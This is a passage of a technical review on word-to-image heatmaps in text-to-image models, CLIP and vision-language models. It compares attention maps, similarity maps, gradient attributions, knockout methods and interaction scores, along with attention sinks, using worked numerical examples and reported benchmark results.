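The shared softmax can distort this map. In the earlier worked example, location 1 (the dog's head) had raw scores of 2, 0 and 0 for the three words, which gave "dog" a weight of 0.79. Location 3 (the body) had scores of 2, 0 and 1, which gave "dog" a weight of 0.67. In joint attention, each location also has scores for the four image tokens. If those scores are 3, 1, 2 and 0 at the head and all 0 at the body, the weight on "dog" falls to 0.18 at the head but only to 0.49 at the body. The body is now much brighter than the head in the map, although the word scores have not changed. Dividing each weight by the location's total weight on words restores 0.79 and 0.67.

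Shin and colleagues compared the top-right and bottom-left blocks within one model, Flux.1-dev. They generated pictures from 100 prompts and outlined the objects with a segmentation model, Grounded SAM2. The block with image positions as queries matched the outlines better in most layers. This is the best-controlled comparison available here, because only the direction of the query changes, not the model, its training or the pictures.

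They explain the result by competition among the keys. A word has a total weight of 1 to divide among them, which dilutes its signal over a large region. But within one head this division scales every patch equally, so it can't change how the patches rank. Another likely cause is that when a patch is the query, the words compete for its weight. A patch of lawn gives most of its text weight to "lawn", which lowers its score for "dog".

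The maps also become noisier as the models grow. Shin and colleagues reduced the noise by keeping the five best layers and smoothing the result. *Seg4Diff* found that the ninth layer gives the best masks in Stable Diffusion 3. Blurring the top-right block in the layers with well-aligned maps made the pictures stop matching their prompts, while blurring it in other layers changed little. The attention in the well-aligned layers therefore affects the picture as well as matching it.

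That one layer reached 89.2% mIoU on Pascal VOC, a standard set of labelled photographs, when given the names of the things in each photograph. Two methods using Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 66.4% and 82.9%. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used one procedure for all models in *ELBO-T2IAlign* and got the opposite order. Before they applied their correction, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 67.6% on Pascal VOC, SDXL 57.7% and Stable Diffusion 3.5 51.2%.

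Differences in scoring and layer selection probably explain much of this disagreement. Zhou and colleagues also had to mark the background, and for Stable Diffusion 3 they averaged all the layers instead of choosing the best one. Their results don't consistently favour separate cross-attention, since SDXL has it but scored below Stable Diffusion 3.5 on the other three datasets.

*Seg4Diff* also replaced the entire prompt with padding tokens, which carry no description. The maps for individual padding tokens still picked out coherent objects or parts. A sharp outline in a word's map is therefore weak evidence that the word caused the object to appear.

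### Comparing outputs instead of weights

Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, obtained better maps from Flux by comparing what the tokens collect through attention. The user lists some concepts, such as "dog", "grass" and "sky", and the method adds a token for each one. The concept tokens attend to the image and to one another. The image and prompt tokens ignore them, so the picture stays the same. In each layer, the method computes

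$$o_c = \text{softmax}(q_c k_{xc}^\top)\, v_{xc}, \qquad \phi = \text{softmax}(o_x o_c^\top)$$

The subscript $c$ stands for the concepts, $x$ for the image tokens and $xc$ for both. The vectors $o_x$ and $o_c$ are the attention outputs, and $\phi$ gives each patch's share for each concept. The final map is the average of $\phi$ over layers.

The map for a word depends on which other concepts the user lists. If a patch's output has dot products of 3, 1 and 0 with the outputs for "dog", "grass" and "sky", the patch's shares for those words are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding the concept "animal" with a dot product of 3 would cut the share for "dog" to 0.46.

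Helbling and colleagues tested the method on photographs by adding noise to each one and passing it through Flux. The table gives the mIoU in percent.

| Method and model | ImageNet-Segmentation | Pascal VOC, one class per image | Pascal VOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM, SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Raw attention, Flux | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention, Flux | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

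The gain was largest when a photograph contained several kinds of object and the map had to separate them. Preventing the concepts from attending to one another lowered the score on ImageNet-Segmentation from 71.0% to 62.0%. However, the paper defines raw attention with words as queries, the direction that Shin and colleagues found weaker, so some of the improvement over raw attention may come from that choice.

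The concept tokens can't influence the image, so the method can map a word that isn't in the prompt. For the same reason, its maps show where a concept appears but not which word in the prompt produced that region.

### Diffusion models that write text

Some VLMs generate their answers by diffusion. They start with a fully masked answer and fill it in over several steps, working on many positions in parallel. *Diffusion-CAM* (Zuo, Li et al., 2026) adapts class activation mapping (CAM) to these models. CAM takes the features of the image tokens in one layer, weights each feature by its effect on the output and adds them up.

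In an autoregressive VLM, each word has its own prediction step, from which a gradient leads back to the image tokens. A diffusion VLM revises the whole answer over many steps, and some of the intermediate states no longer contain the image tokens. In LaViDa, the model in the paper's worked case, only the earliest step contains all of them. Diffusion-CAM therefore looks for a step with the full set and computes

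$$w_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_c(i,j)}, \qquad M = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_c w_c A_c\right)$$

Here $A_c$ is feature $c$ on the grid of $H$ by $W$ image tokens, $\mathcal{L}$ is the sum of the final logits for the chosen answer tokens, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Four further operations clean the map by smoothing it, treating weak and strong areas differently, dimming the background, and subtracting signals linked to repeated words such as "the".

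On COCO photographs, the full method reached an IoU of 30.1%, compared with 20.0% for LLaVA-CAM, a method made for autoregressive VLMs. On GranDf, a smaller set with detailed outlines, it scored 28.4%, versus 20.4% for the best older method.

The four cleaning operations account for nearly all of the gain. Without them, the score on COCO was 20.1%, about the same as LLaVA-CAM's, and smoothing alone raised it to 25.9%. All of the paper's measures compare the maps with outlines, so they test plausibility, not faithfulness, although the subtitle describes the explanations as "faithful". The results show that an existing gradient method doesn't become precise just because the model uses diffusion. However, Zuo and colleagues didn't score LaViDa's attention weights, so they didn't test a DAAM-style map of the model.

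### VLMs with cross-attention layers

Llama-3.2-Vision has separate cross-attention layers but generates text autoregressively. In those layers, the query comes from a text position and the keys come from the image, so the softmax runs over image patches. The weights on the patches therefore sum to 1 even for a word like "the", which names nothing in the picture.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* that the cross-attention weights went to much the same image tokens whichever text token was the query. A map for "dog" would then look much like a map for "lawn". The pattern was also stable across cross-attention layers. However, they summed the heads before examining the pattern, so the maps from individual heads may still differ between words.

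The favoured tokens carry useful information. When Lee and colleagues kept about 41% of the image tokens, chosen by attention, the 11-billion-parameter model scored 71.4 on SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, compared with 72.6 with all the tokens and 67.0 with a random half. Keeping every second token, regardless of attention, gave 71.8, so on this benchmark broad coverage of the picture worked as well as selecting tokens by attention.

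Attention maps from older models looked more promising in examples. *A Frustratingly Simple Approach for End-to-End Image Captioning* (2022) averaged the heads in the last cross-attention layer of a captioning model and showed maps for two photographs. The maps for "boy" and "cat" followed the outlines of the boy and the cat, but the map for "ball" also had high scores on the bat, and the map for "bat" had high scores on the ball. In *Pix2seq* (2021), a model that writes the coordinates and class of each object as tokens, attention was spread out at the first coordinate and then settled on the object. None of these three papers reports an overlap score for the attention maps, so their localisation can't be compared directly with DAAM's.

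### What the comparisons can separate

| Model | What it generates, and how | Where text and image meet | Finding about the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 | Image, by diffusion | Cross-attention, image queries | Good overlap on generated images |
| Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux | Image, by diffusion | Joint attention | Good overlap in selected layers |
| Xia and colleagues' model | Image, scale by scale | Cross-attention | Rough location, judged by eye |
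| LlamaGen | Image, token by token | Joint attention with a causal mask | Little spatial structure, judged by eye |
| LaViDa | Text, by diffusion | Joint attention | Gradient map needs heavy cleaning; attention not scored |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | Text, token by token | Cross-attention, text queries | Similar weights for every word, judged by eye |

Neither diffusion nor a separate cross-attention layer is necessary for a usable map. Xia and colleagues' model produces a rough map without diffusion, and Flux produces one without separate cross-attention. Results from Llama-3.2-Vision suggest that separate cross-attention isn't sufficient, at least when all its heads are added together.

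The models with usable maps also all have image positions that query the words, and they work on a whole grid of positions in parallel. LlamaGen's image positions query the words too, but it fills the grid one token at a time, so the order of generation is a plausible cause of its poor maps. The comparison can't establish this, because the models also differ in size, training data and text encoder. A direct test, which none of these papers reports, would train the same image generator on the same captions twice, once in parallel and once token by token, and score both sets of word maps against outlines.

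## Maps from models that score how well text matches an image

Because CLIP encodes the image and the text separately, no attention weight connects a word to a patch. Its image encoder adds one extra token to the image tokens, the class token, which collects information from the patches through attention. After the last layer, CLIP keeps only the class token and projects it into a vector $M_I$. The output is the cosine similarity of this vector and the caption's vector $M_T$:

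$$s = \frac{M_I \cdot M_T}{\|M_I\|\,\|M_T\|}$$

Training raises $s$ for matching pictures and captions and lowers it for mismatched pairs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, point out that the final image tokens are not used to compute $s$. The class token is computed from the image tokens as they enter the last layer, so those inputs have to carry useful information. But training does not reward the final token of a dog patch for resembling the word "dog". *TraceCLIP* (2026) describes the match between patches and text as only indirectly constrained.

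### The naive map and its two failures

The final image tokens can still go through the same projection as the class token. This gives each patch $i$ a vector $m_i$ of the right length to compare with the text. The naive map is the cosine similarity of $m_i$ and $M_T$ at every patch, enlarged to the size of the image and rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, tested this map on five versions of CLIP and found that it gives the background higher scores than the object. The mean score contrast, which is the average score inside the object's outline minus the average outside it, was negative for all five versions on all four datasets. For ViT-B/16, which uses 16-pixel patches, the contrast on Pascal VOC was −19.9% and the mIoU was 17.4%.

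Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already reported the reversal in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* and tried inverting the map. Inverting it raises the mIoU in the same test to 37.4%, so the naive map contains information about location, but often with the wrong sign.

The other failure is noise, in which bright spots appear at scattered positions unrelated to the text. In the 2023 tests, an empty string produced spots in much the same places, so a large part of the naive score can't depend on the word.

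### How the patches mix

An image token initially describes one patch, but in each layer it receives information from other tokens through attention. The encoder adds this information to the token's existing content, a step called a residual connection, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token separately. If the token at a lawn patch attends mostly to the dog's head, the information it receives is mostly about the dog, and the naive map displays that information on the lawn.

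*LoCo* (2026) identifies CLIP's last layer as a major source of this mixing. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) adds that attention in this layer spreads broadly over the image, which makes the patches harder to tell apart.

A few patches lose almost all their local content. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that some image tokens have unusually long vectors and hold less information about their own patch. A classifier given just one of these tokens could name the subject of the whole picture much more accurately than one given an ordinary token. The paper hypothesises that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image. It proposes adding spare tokens, called registers, for this purpose.

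*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long tokens to a small set of neurons that add very large values to them, typically in uniform areas such as plain background. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) investigates whether information flowing back from the class token into the image tokens is another cause. The two explanations are compatible, since the first concerns how the tokens become long and the second concerns where their global content comes from.

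A map that highlights empty sky can therefore be correct. If the class token reads information about the dog from a token in the sky, a map of where the model reads information should mark the sky, but a map of where the dog is should not. But CLIP doesn't seem to need these tokens in its final layers. When *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) replaced them there with ordinary nearby tokens, CLIP's retrieval scores on two datasets rose by 0.1 to 2.3 percentage points.

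### Repairing the similarity map

The repair by Li and colleagues, CLIP Surgery, needs no training. It replaces the usual match between queries and keys with a match between values:

$$A_{\text{con}} = \text{softmax}(\beta\, V V^\top)\, V$$

Here $V$ holds the value vectors of all the tokens and $\beta$ is a scale that CLIP learned. Each token now attends mostly to itself and to tokens with similar value vectors, so a dog patch attends to other dog patches.

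Changing several layers this way would disrupt the model, because later layers were trained on the original inputs. CLIP Surgery therefore keeps the original computation and adds a second path beside it. From the seventh layer on, the second path collects the outputs of the new attention and skips the feed-forward networks.

The last step removes the noise by subtracting what a patch's scores for different words have in common. Suppose a noisy patch scores 0.30 for "dog", 0.29 for "lawn" and 0.31 for "sky", while a patch on the dog scores 0.28, 0.19 and 0.19. The noisy patch has the higher score for "dog". After subtracting each patch's average, the noisy patch scores 0.00 for "dog" and the dog patch scores 0.06. The actual method gives more weight to words that match the picture well, and subtracts the scores for an empty string when there is only one text.

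On Pascal VOC, CLIP Surgery raised the mIoU of ViT-B/16 from 17.4% to 55.8% and the score contrast from −19.9% to 41.6%. Most of the improvement came from changing the attention. On the Pascal Context dataset, replacing only the last attention layer raised the contrast from −16.7% to 29.1%, and the full method raised it to 34.3%.

The reason the original map is reversed is less clear. In 2022, Li and colleagues attributed the reversal to the way CLIP pools the patches into one vector. They froze the encoder, trained new projections with three kinds of pooling, and found that only max pooling, which keeps the highest value of each feature across the patches, scored the object higher than the background. An encoder with much cleaner attention still produced a reversed map. The 2023 result shows that changing the attention can correct the map without changing the pooling, but the 2022 experiment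 suggests that clean attention alone isn't enough.

Several later methods also change the last layer. According to *LoCo*, SCLIP matches queries with queries and keys with keys, and ClearCLIP also removes the final residual connection and feed-forward network. These methods produce patch vectors that the original model never used. CLIP's score still comes from the unmodified class token, so an accurate map made from these vectors shows where the object is but not which patches raised the score. Zhao and colleagues make the same objection to similarity maps in general.

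### Splitting the score into patch contributions

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, start from the class token that CLIP does use. Because of the residual connections, its final state is the sum of everything that the layers added to it. Each attention head's addition is in turn a sum over tokens, so

$$M_I = \sum_{l,h}\sum_{i=0}^{N} c_{i,l,h} + r, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

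Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is token $i$ as it enters layer $l$, with $i = 0$ for the class token, and $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the class token's attention weight on token $i$ in head $h$. The matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ maps the token to the vector that the head outputs for it, $P$ is the final projection, and $r$ contains the starting class token and the feed-forward terms. CLIP also normalises its vectors, but for a given image this amounts to a fixed rescaling and shift, so the sum still holds.

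The score of patch $i$ is its total contribution in the direction of the text, $\sum_{l,h} c_{i,l,h} \cdot M_T$. The following invented example has three patches and two heads, the text is "dog", and the class token gives itself no weight. "Match" is the dot product of the text vector with the head's output if all its attention went to that patch.

| Patch | Head A: weight × match | Head B: weight × match | Contribution |
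|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Dog's body | 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lawn | 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2 | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1 | −0.1 |

The contributions add up to 1.5. If $r$ adds 0.2, the dot product of the image and text vectors is 1.7, and dividing by both vectors' lengths gives the cosine similarity. In head A the lawn receives the most attention but lowers the score, which an attention map alone would not show.

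The feed-forward terms matter little. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced all of them with their averages over many pictures, classification accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Nearly all of the direct contribution comes from the last four attention layers. On ImageNet-Segmentation, the patch map scored 54.5% mIoU, compared with 43.8% for raw attention and 47.5% for the best older method. Before scoring the map, Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted the average map over all class names, a step similar to the noise removal in CLIP Surgery.

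An experiment on the Waterbirds dataset supports the split by heads. The background can mislead a classifier in this dataset because waterbirds usually appear over water. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contributions of heads that mostly encode places and positions with their averages. In ViT-L/14, this raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads instead gave at most 57.7% in five attempts.

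The sum leaves out indirect effects. If information passes from the dog's head to the lawn token in the third layer, and from the lawn token to the class token in the eleventh, the sum attributes it to the lawn. The split also describes one completed run and doesn't predict what happens when a patch is removed. Removing a patch changes the other tokens, and the softmax redistributes the patch's attention weight.

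Patch contributions can be too uneven to outline a region, since each position has its own score regardless of its neighbours. *TraceCLIP* starts from the same kind of contribution but uses the scores to control how similar patches share information, which gives more coherent regions.

### Weighting patches by their effect on the score

Zhao and colleagues use gradients from the similarity score, but only for the last attention layer. Let $o$ be that layer's output at the class token and $v_{ic}$ entry $c$ of patch $i$'s value vector. The Grad-ECLIP score is

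$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\right), \qquad w_c = \frac{\partial s}{\partial o_c}, \qquad \lambda_i = \Phi(q_{\text{cls}} \cdot k_i)$$

The weight $w_c$ measures how strongly entry $c$ of the output affects the match with the text. The function $\Phi$ rescales the class token's raw attention scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If $\lambda_i$ were the softmax weight instead, the sum would be approximately the last layer's share of the patch contributions above.

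Zhao and colleagues rejected the softmax weight because it leaves only a few patches visible. For example, with raw scores of 8, 6 and 0, the softmax gives weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.00, while the rescaling gives 1, 0.75 and 0. The rescaling therefore makes the second patch easy to see, even though that patch contributed little to the class token.

They also merged the attention heads into one when making the maps. With the original heads, the maps included some of the object's surroundings. The merged versions look cleaner, but they come from a slightly altered model, and the surroundings may have contributed to the original score.

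Grad-ECLIP did well on deletion and insertion tests that tracked classification accuracy on ImageNet. Its area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, was 0.246, compared with 0.312 for CLIP Surgery. The two nearly tied on insertion, at 0.384 and 0.383 respectively. Adding more layers to the image map made it less faithful.

The brightest point of a Grad-ECLIP map fell on the object in 89% of pictures, compared with 58% for CLIP Surgery. But CLIP Surgery's maps matched the object's area better, with an IoU of 0.35 against 0.29. Grad-ECLIP is also faster, taking 0.02 seconds per picture instead of 2.9.

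In a user study, 34 people guessed which of two captions CLIP would score higher. They were right 67.6% of the time without the maps and 80.0% with them. But everyone did the round without maps first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The reported significance (p = 0.032) also holds only for a one-sided test.

### Blocking a whole concept

A gradient describes the effect of a small change. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, test a large one by applying attention knockout to groups of patches. Their method, cluster-based concept importance (CCI), sorts the image tokens into groups with similar vectors, seven in the paper's illustration. It then blocks all attention to one group in every layer and head, and measures the new similarity $s_k$. The group's weight is its share of the total drop:

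$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_{m}(s - s_m)}$$

Suppose a picture scores 0.30 for "dog", and the score falls to 0.21 without the dog patches, 0.27 without the lead and 0.28 without the lawn. The drops are 0.09, 0.03 and 0.02. Dividing each by their sum, 0.14, gives weights of 0.64, 0.21 and 0.14. Every patch in a group gets the same score.

Blocking every layer also cuts the indirect routes that patch contributions leave out. Grouping helps with the earlier two-dog problem, where removing either dog changes little because the other remains. If both dogs fall into one group, CCI removes them together. However, the weights can become unstable if blocking some groups raises the similarity, because those increases partly cancel the drops in the denominator.

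Agarwal and colleagues report these results on ImageNet with ViT-B/16. MaskCLIP, in the second row, is a similarity map made from the last layer's value vectors.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 |

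CCI has the best deletion score even though it gives equal values to whole groups of patches, so equal values can't fully explain CLIP Surgery's poor score. *Grad-ECLIP* attributes that score to CLIP Surgery giving nearly equal values to the whole object, which prevents the test from removing the most important pixels first.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the maps with a segmentation model's outlines of the objects to find which of CLIP's errors were caused by the background. The background caused 9.1% of its errors on ImageNet, while 46.6% were confusions between similar classes, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang.

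They also built a benchmark, COVAR, that deliberately varies the background. An image-editing model placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of surroundings, producing 33,000 pictures. Changes to size, viewpoint, orientation and position brought the total to 396,000. When only the background changed, the accuracy of ViT-B/16 fell by an average of 23.8 percentage points, though it hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others.

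Across 18 contrastive models, the background caused 14% to 36% of errors on the pictures with new backgrounds. When the objects also changed size, the range was 28% to 51%. Larger models were more accurate but still made many of these errors. The accuracy figures don't depend on CCI, but the breakdown by kind of error does, so it could be wrong if the maps are inaccurate.

### Why a similarity score needs pairs

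The maps described so far give each patch one score for the whole text. For the caption "a dog on a lawn", such a map can mark both the dog and the lawn, but it can't show which word each one matched. Entering "dog" alone gives a map for that word, but the text vector and similarity score are then different from those for the full caption.

The dot product multiplies features of the image by features of the text, so a patch's effect depends on which words are present. An interaction term isolates this joint effect. Suppose the full picture and caption score 0.30. The score is 0.12 without the dog patches, 0.14 without the word "dog" and 0.10 without either. The interaction is

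$$0.30 - 0.12 - 0.14 + 0.10 = 0.14$$

If the corresponding scores for the lawn patches and the word "dog" are 0.30, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.11, the interaction is only 0.03. The dog patches support the word "dog" much more than the lawn patches do, even if both raise the score of the whole caption.

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, calculate such terms for every word and patch with gradients. They compare the picture $a$ with a black image $r_a$, and the caption $b$ with a row of padding tokens $r_b$:

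$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i \left(\sum_k J^a_{ki} J^b_{kj}\right) (b - r_b)_j$$

The matrix $J^a$ contains the gradient of each entry $k$ of the image vector with respect to each image feature $i$, averaged along a straight line from $r_a$ to $a$. $J^b$ is the equivalent for the text. The calculation can be split into two matrices because neither encoder receives the other's input. Summing over the features that belong to each word and each patch gives one score per word-patch pair, and the scores for one word across all patches form that word's map.

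On COCO photographs, the highest-scoring patch for an object's name fell inside the object's box in 79.0% of cases with OpenAI's CLIP, compared with 54.6% for the best of four earlier pairwise methods. A pairwise form of the naive map, which multiplies the final vectors of words and patches, did worse in a deletion test than removing patches in random order.

When a picture and its caption contained two different objects, the score between an object's name and its own region was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the score between the name and the other object's region was negative in 65.6%. A mismatch between a word and a region can therefore lower CLIP's score for the caption. About half of the worst localisation failures involved scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and offices.

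Further training on COCO captions, without any boxes or outlines, raised an openly trained CLIP model's score on the same localisation test from 63.3% to 83.2%. Moeller and colleagues usually apply the method to the second-last layer, where each token already contains information from other tokens, so a score applies to a position in that layer and corresponds only loosely to the original patch.

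Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, estimate interactions without gradients. Their method, FixLIP, hides many random combinations of patches and words and records the similarity $\nu(M)$ for each set $M$ that remains visible. It then fits a simpler formula to these scores:

$$\nu(M) \approx e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{\{i,j\}}$$

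Each $e_i$ is the effect of one patch or word on its own, and each $e_{\{i,j\}}$ is the extra effect of two together. A pair can be two patches, two words, or one of each. The parameter $p$ is the probability that each token stays visible. Values above 0.5 keep most of the input intact, which avoids images so incomplete that CLIP's scores for them mean little.

An input with 196 patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs, and the number grows quickly with input size, so for larger inputs FixLIP keeps only the tokens with the strongest individual effects. Sampling takes less computation because CLIP encodes images and text separately. After encoding 1,000 versions of the picture and 1,000 of the caption, FixLIP can combine them into a million similarity scores.

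Baniecki and colleagues tested the pairs by combining four pictures into one and writing captions that named one to four of the objects. The score is the share of total interaction strength that has the right sign, which is positive between a word and the picture it names and negative between a word and the other pictures.

| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
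| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Moeller and colleagues' method | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FixLIP, $p = 0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Grad-ECLIP's fall is partly due to the test's design, because a single map can't assign different pictures to different words. FixLIP did better than both other methods on deletion and insertion tests. Baniecki and colleagues think the gradient-based pairs did poorly there because they leave out the individual effects and the interactions within the picture or caption.

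In one FixLIP example, the strongest interaction linked the text token "doll" to an image patch containing the printed word "dollar", an error that a map for the whole caption could hide. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) has since applied FixLIP to a medical contrastive model. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses the gradient-based pairs to predict where people look.

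### Choosing a map for location, routing or dependence

For location, CLIP Surgery is the better choice when the whole object has to be covered, and Grad-ECLIP when one reliable point is enough.

Patch contributions show most directly which patches passed information to the class token, because they are computed from the attention weights and values of the actual run. They can correctly mark a patch of sky that passed on information about the dog, but they can't show where in the image that information originally came from.

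Among methods that test what the score depends on, CCI suits questions about a region and the whole text, such as whether the picture would still match "dog" without the lead. FixLIP suits questions about one word in a longer caption, such as whether the lead supports "dog" or "walk". Both methods change the input or the attention and measure the new score, so their results apply to that kind of change. The comparisons by Agarwal and colleagues and by Baniecki and colleagues both omit patch contributions, and neither compares CCI with FixLIP. It is therefore unclear which of these methods is the most faithful, even when nobody has deliberately manipulated the heatmaps.

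## Why raw attention misleads in models that answer in text

A VLM such as LLaVA computes attention weights between words and patches, which CLIP doesn't, so something like DAAM's procedure will run on it. For one word of the answer, it has three steps:

1. Find the position that predicts the word, and take its attention weights on the image tokens in every layer and head.
2. Average these weights over the heads and layers.
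3. Arrange the averages in the grid of patches, enlarge the grid to the size of the image and divide by the largest value.

With $t$ for the predicting position, $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, the score of image token $j$ before rescaling is

$$m_j = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\ell,h}_{t,j}$$

It is easy to choose the wrong $t$ because the model predicts "green" at the position of the token before it. At the position of "green" itself, the model is already predicting the next word. Some published maps, including those in *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), use the word's own position. For a generated word, these maps show attention after the model has chosen the word.

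Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) still use this kind of map in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*. They combine the attention of all heads and layers to show which parts of a chart a model attends to for each answer token. They report that a deletion test supports the maps' causal faithfulness, so the procedure can work, at least on charts.

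### Text takes most of the weight

In a VLM, image tokens share the attention weight with the system instructions, the question and the answer so far. *Seeing but Not Believing* found that the average image token in LLaVA-1.5 received less attention than the average text token in every layer.

A single text token received 40% to 65% of the attention from the question's tokens in the seven VLMs that Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. Such a token is called an attention sink, because it receives a lot of attention regardless of its content or the question. The marker at the start of the sequence is a typical example.

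Image tokens can be sinks too. Suppose an image has 16 patches, one of which contains the dog that the word names. The text gets 0.85 of the attention weight, a sink patch in the sky gets 0.12, the dog patch gets 0.01, and the other 14 patches share the remaining 0.02.

| Tokens | Attention weight | Brightness after rescaling | Brightness without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text tokens | 0.85 | not in the map | not in the map |
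| Sink patch in the sky | 0.12 | 1.00 | left out |
| Dog patch | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Each other patch | 0.0014 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The rescaled map has one bright square in the sky, and the dog is almost as dark as the background. At DAAM's threshold of 0.4, the mask contains only the sky patch, so its IoU with the dog is 0. Yet the dog patch has seven times the weight of an ordinary patch, and it is the brightest patch in the map without the sink.

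As in DAAM, rescaling also hides how little weight the map started from.

Averaging over heads can make the problem worse, because only a few heads localise objects well and a plain average can easily dilute their signal. The dog's 0.01 could be the average of ten heads, one with a weight of 0.10 on the dog and nine with none. If all ten put 0.12 on the sky, the sink's average is still 0.12.

### Why some patches are bright for every word

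Kang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 gave high attention to the same few irrelevant patches whether the word was "knife" or "cup". Most of these visual attention sinks were in the background. Their vectors had extremely large values in a few fixed entries, and the sequence's opening marker had its large values in the same entries. To identify sinks, they compared these entries with the typical size of all $D$ entries in the token's vector $x$:

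$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{|x[d]|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} x[i]^2}}$$

The set $\mathcal{D}$ depends on the language model inside the VLM. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, it contains entries 1415 and 2533. A token counts as a sink if $\phi(x)$ is at least 20.

Blocking the text's attention to the visual sinks hardly changed the models' performance, while blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it significantly. A token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. For example, a token with a weight of 0.01 and a value vector of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.02, which is more than the 0.012 from a token with a weight of 0.12 and a value vector of length 0.1. Kang and colleagues measured much smaller contributions from the sinks than from other image tokens.

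This doesn't explain why the sinks attract attention. Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause in ten VLMs, using questions about small details in large photographs. They defined a sink as an image token outside the region the question was about that received at least 100 times the attention it would have if the attention on the image were spread evenly. In seven of the models, sinks received between 24% and 81% of the attention on the image at the layer where they were strongest. In the other three, they received at most 12%.

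The sinks' keys point in nearly the same direction as the key of the text sink. If the text sink's key matches almost every query, an image token whose key points the same way will also score highly with almost every query, whatever its patch contains. Zhang and colleagues measured the alignment after subtracting the average image key $\bar{k}$:

$$\tilde{c}_j = \frac{(k_j - \bar{k}) \cdot (k_{\text{sink}} - \bar{k})}{\|k_j - \bar{k}\|\,\|k_{\text{sink}} - \bar{k}\|}$$

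This measure separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly in all seven models. The overall size of a token's vector separated them in some model families but not in others.

In four of the seven models, removing the text sink's direction from the image sinks' keys reduced those sinks' share of the image attention to zero, while removing a random direction left it unchanged. Giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key in the same models raised their combined share to 91–97%. The alignment between the keys is therefore a cause of the attention, at least in these models.

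The language model seems to matter more than the image encoder. Sinks received 2% of the image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which has the same image encoder but a different language model. The two versions may also differ in their training, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the language model caused the difference.

### What happens when the sinks are removed

To remove sinks throughout a model, Zhang and colleagues changed only the part of each sink's key that lies along the text sink's direction $\hat{u}$, setting it to the median for image tokens:

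$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \left(k_j \cdot \hat{u} - \operatorname{median}_{i}(k_i \cdot \hat{u})\right)\hat{u}$$

In the same four models, the freed attention went back to the text sink, whose share rose by 10 to 21 percentage points. The attention on the region in question stayed the same, and accuracy changed by at most three points. But the brightest patch in the map, which was never in the correct region before the edit, was there in 16% to 72% of images afterwards, depending on the model.

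Cleaning the map matters when another program uses it. Zhang and colleagues cropped the photograph to the window that received the most attention, then showed the model the crop as a close-up. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the relevant object in 78% of cases using the raw map and 10% using the cleaned one.

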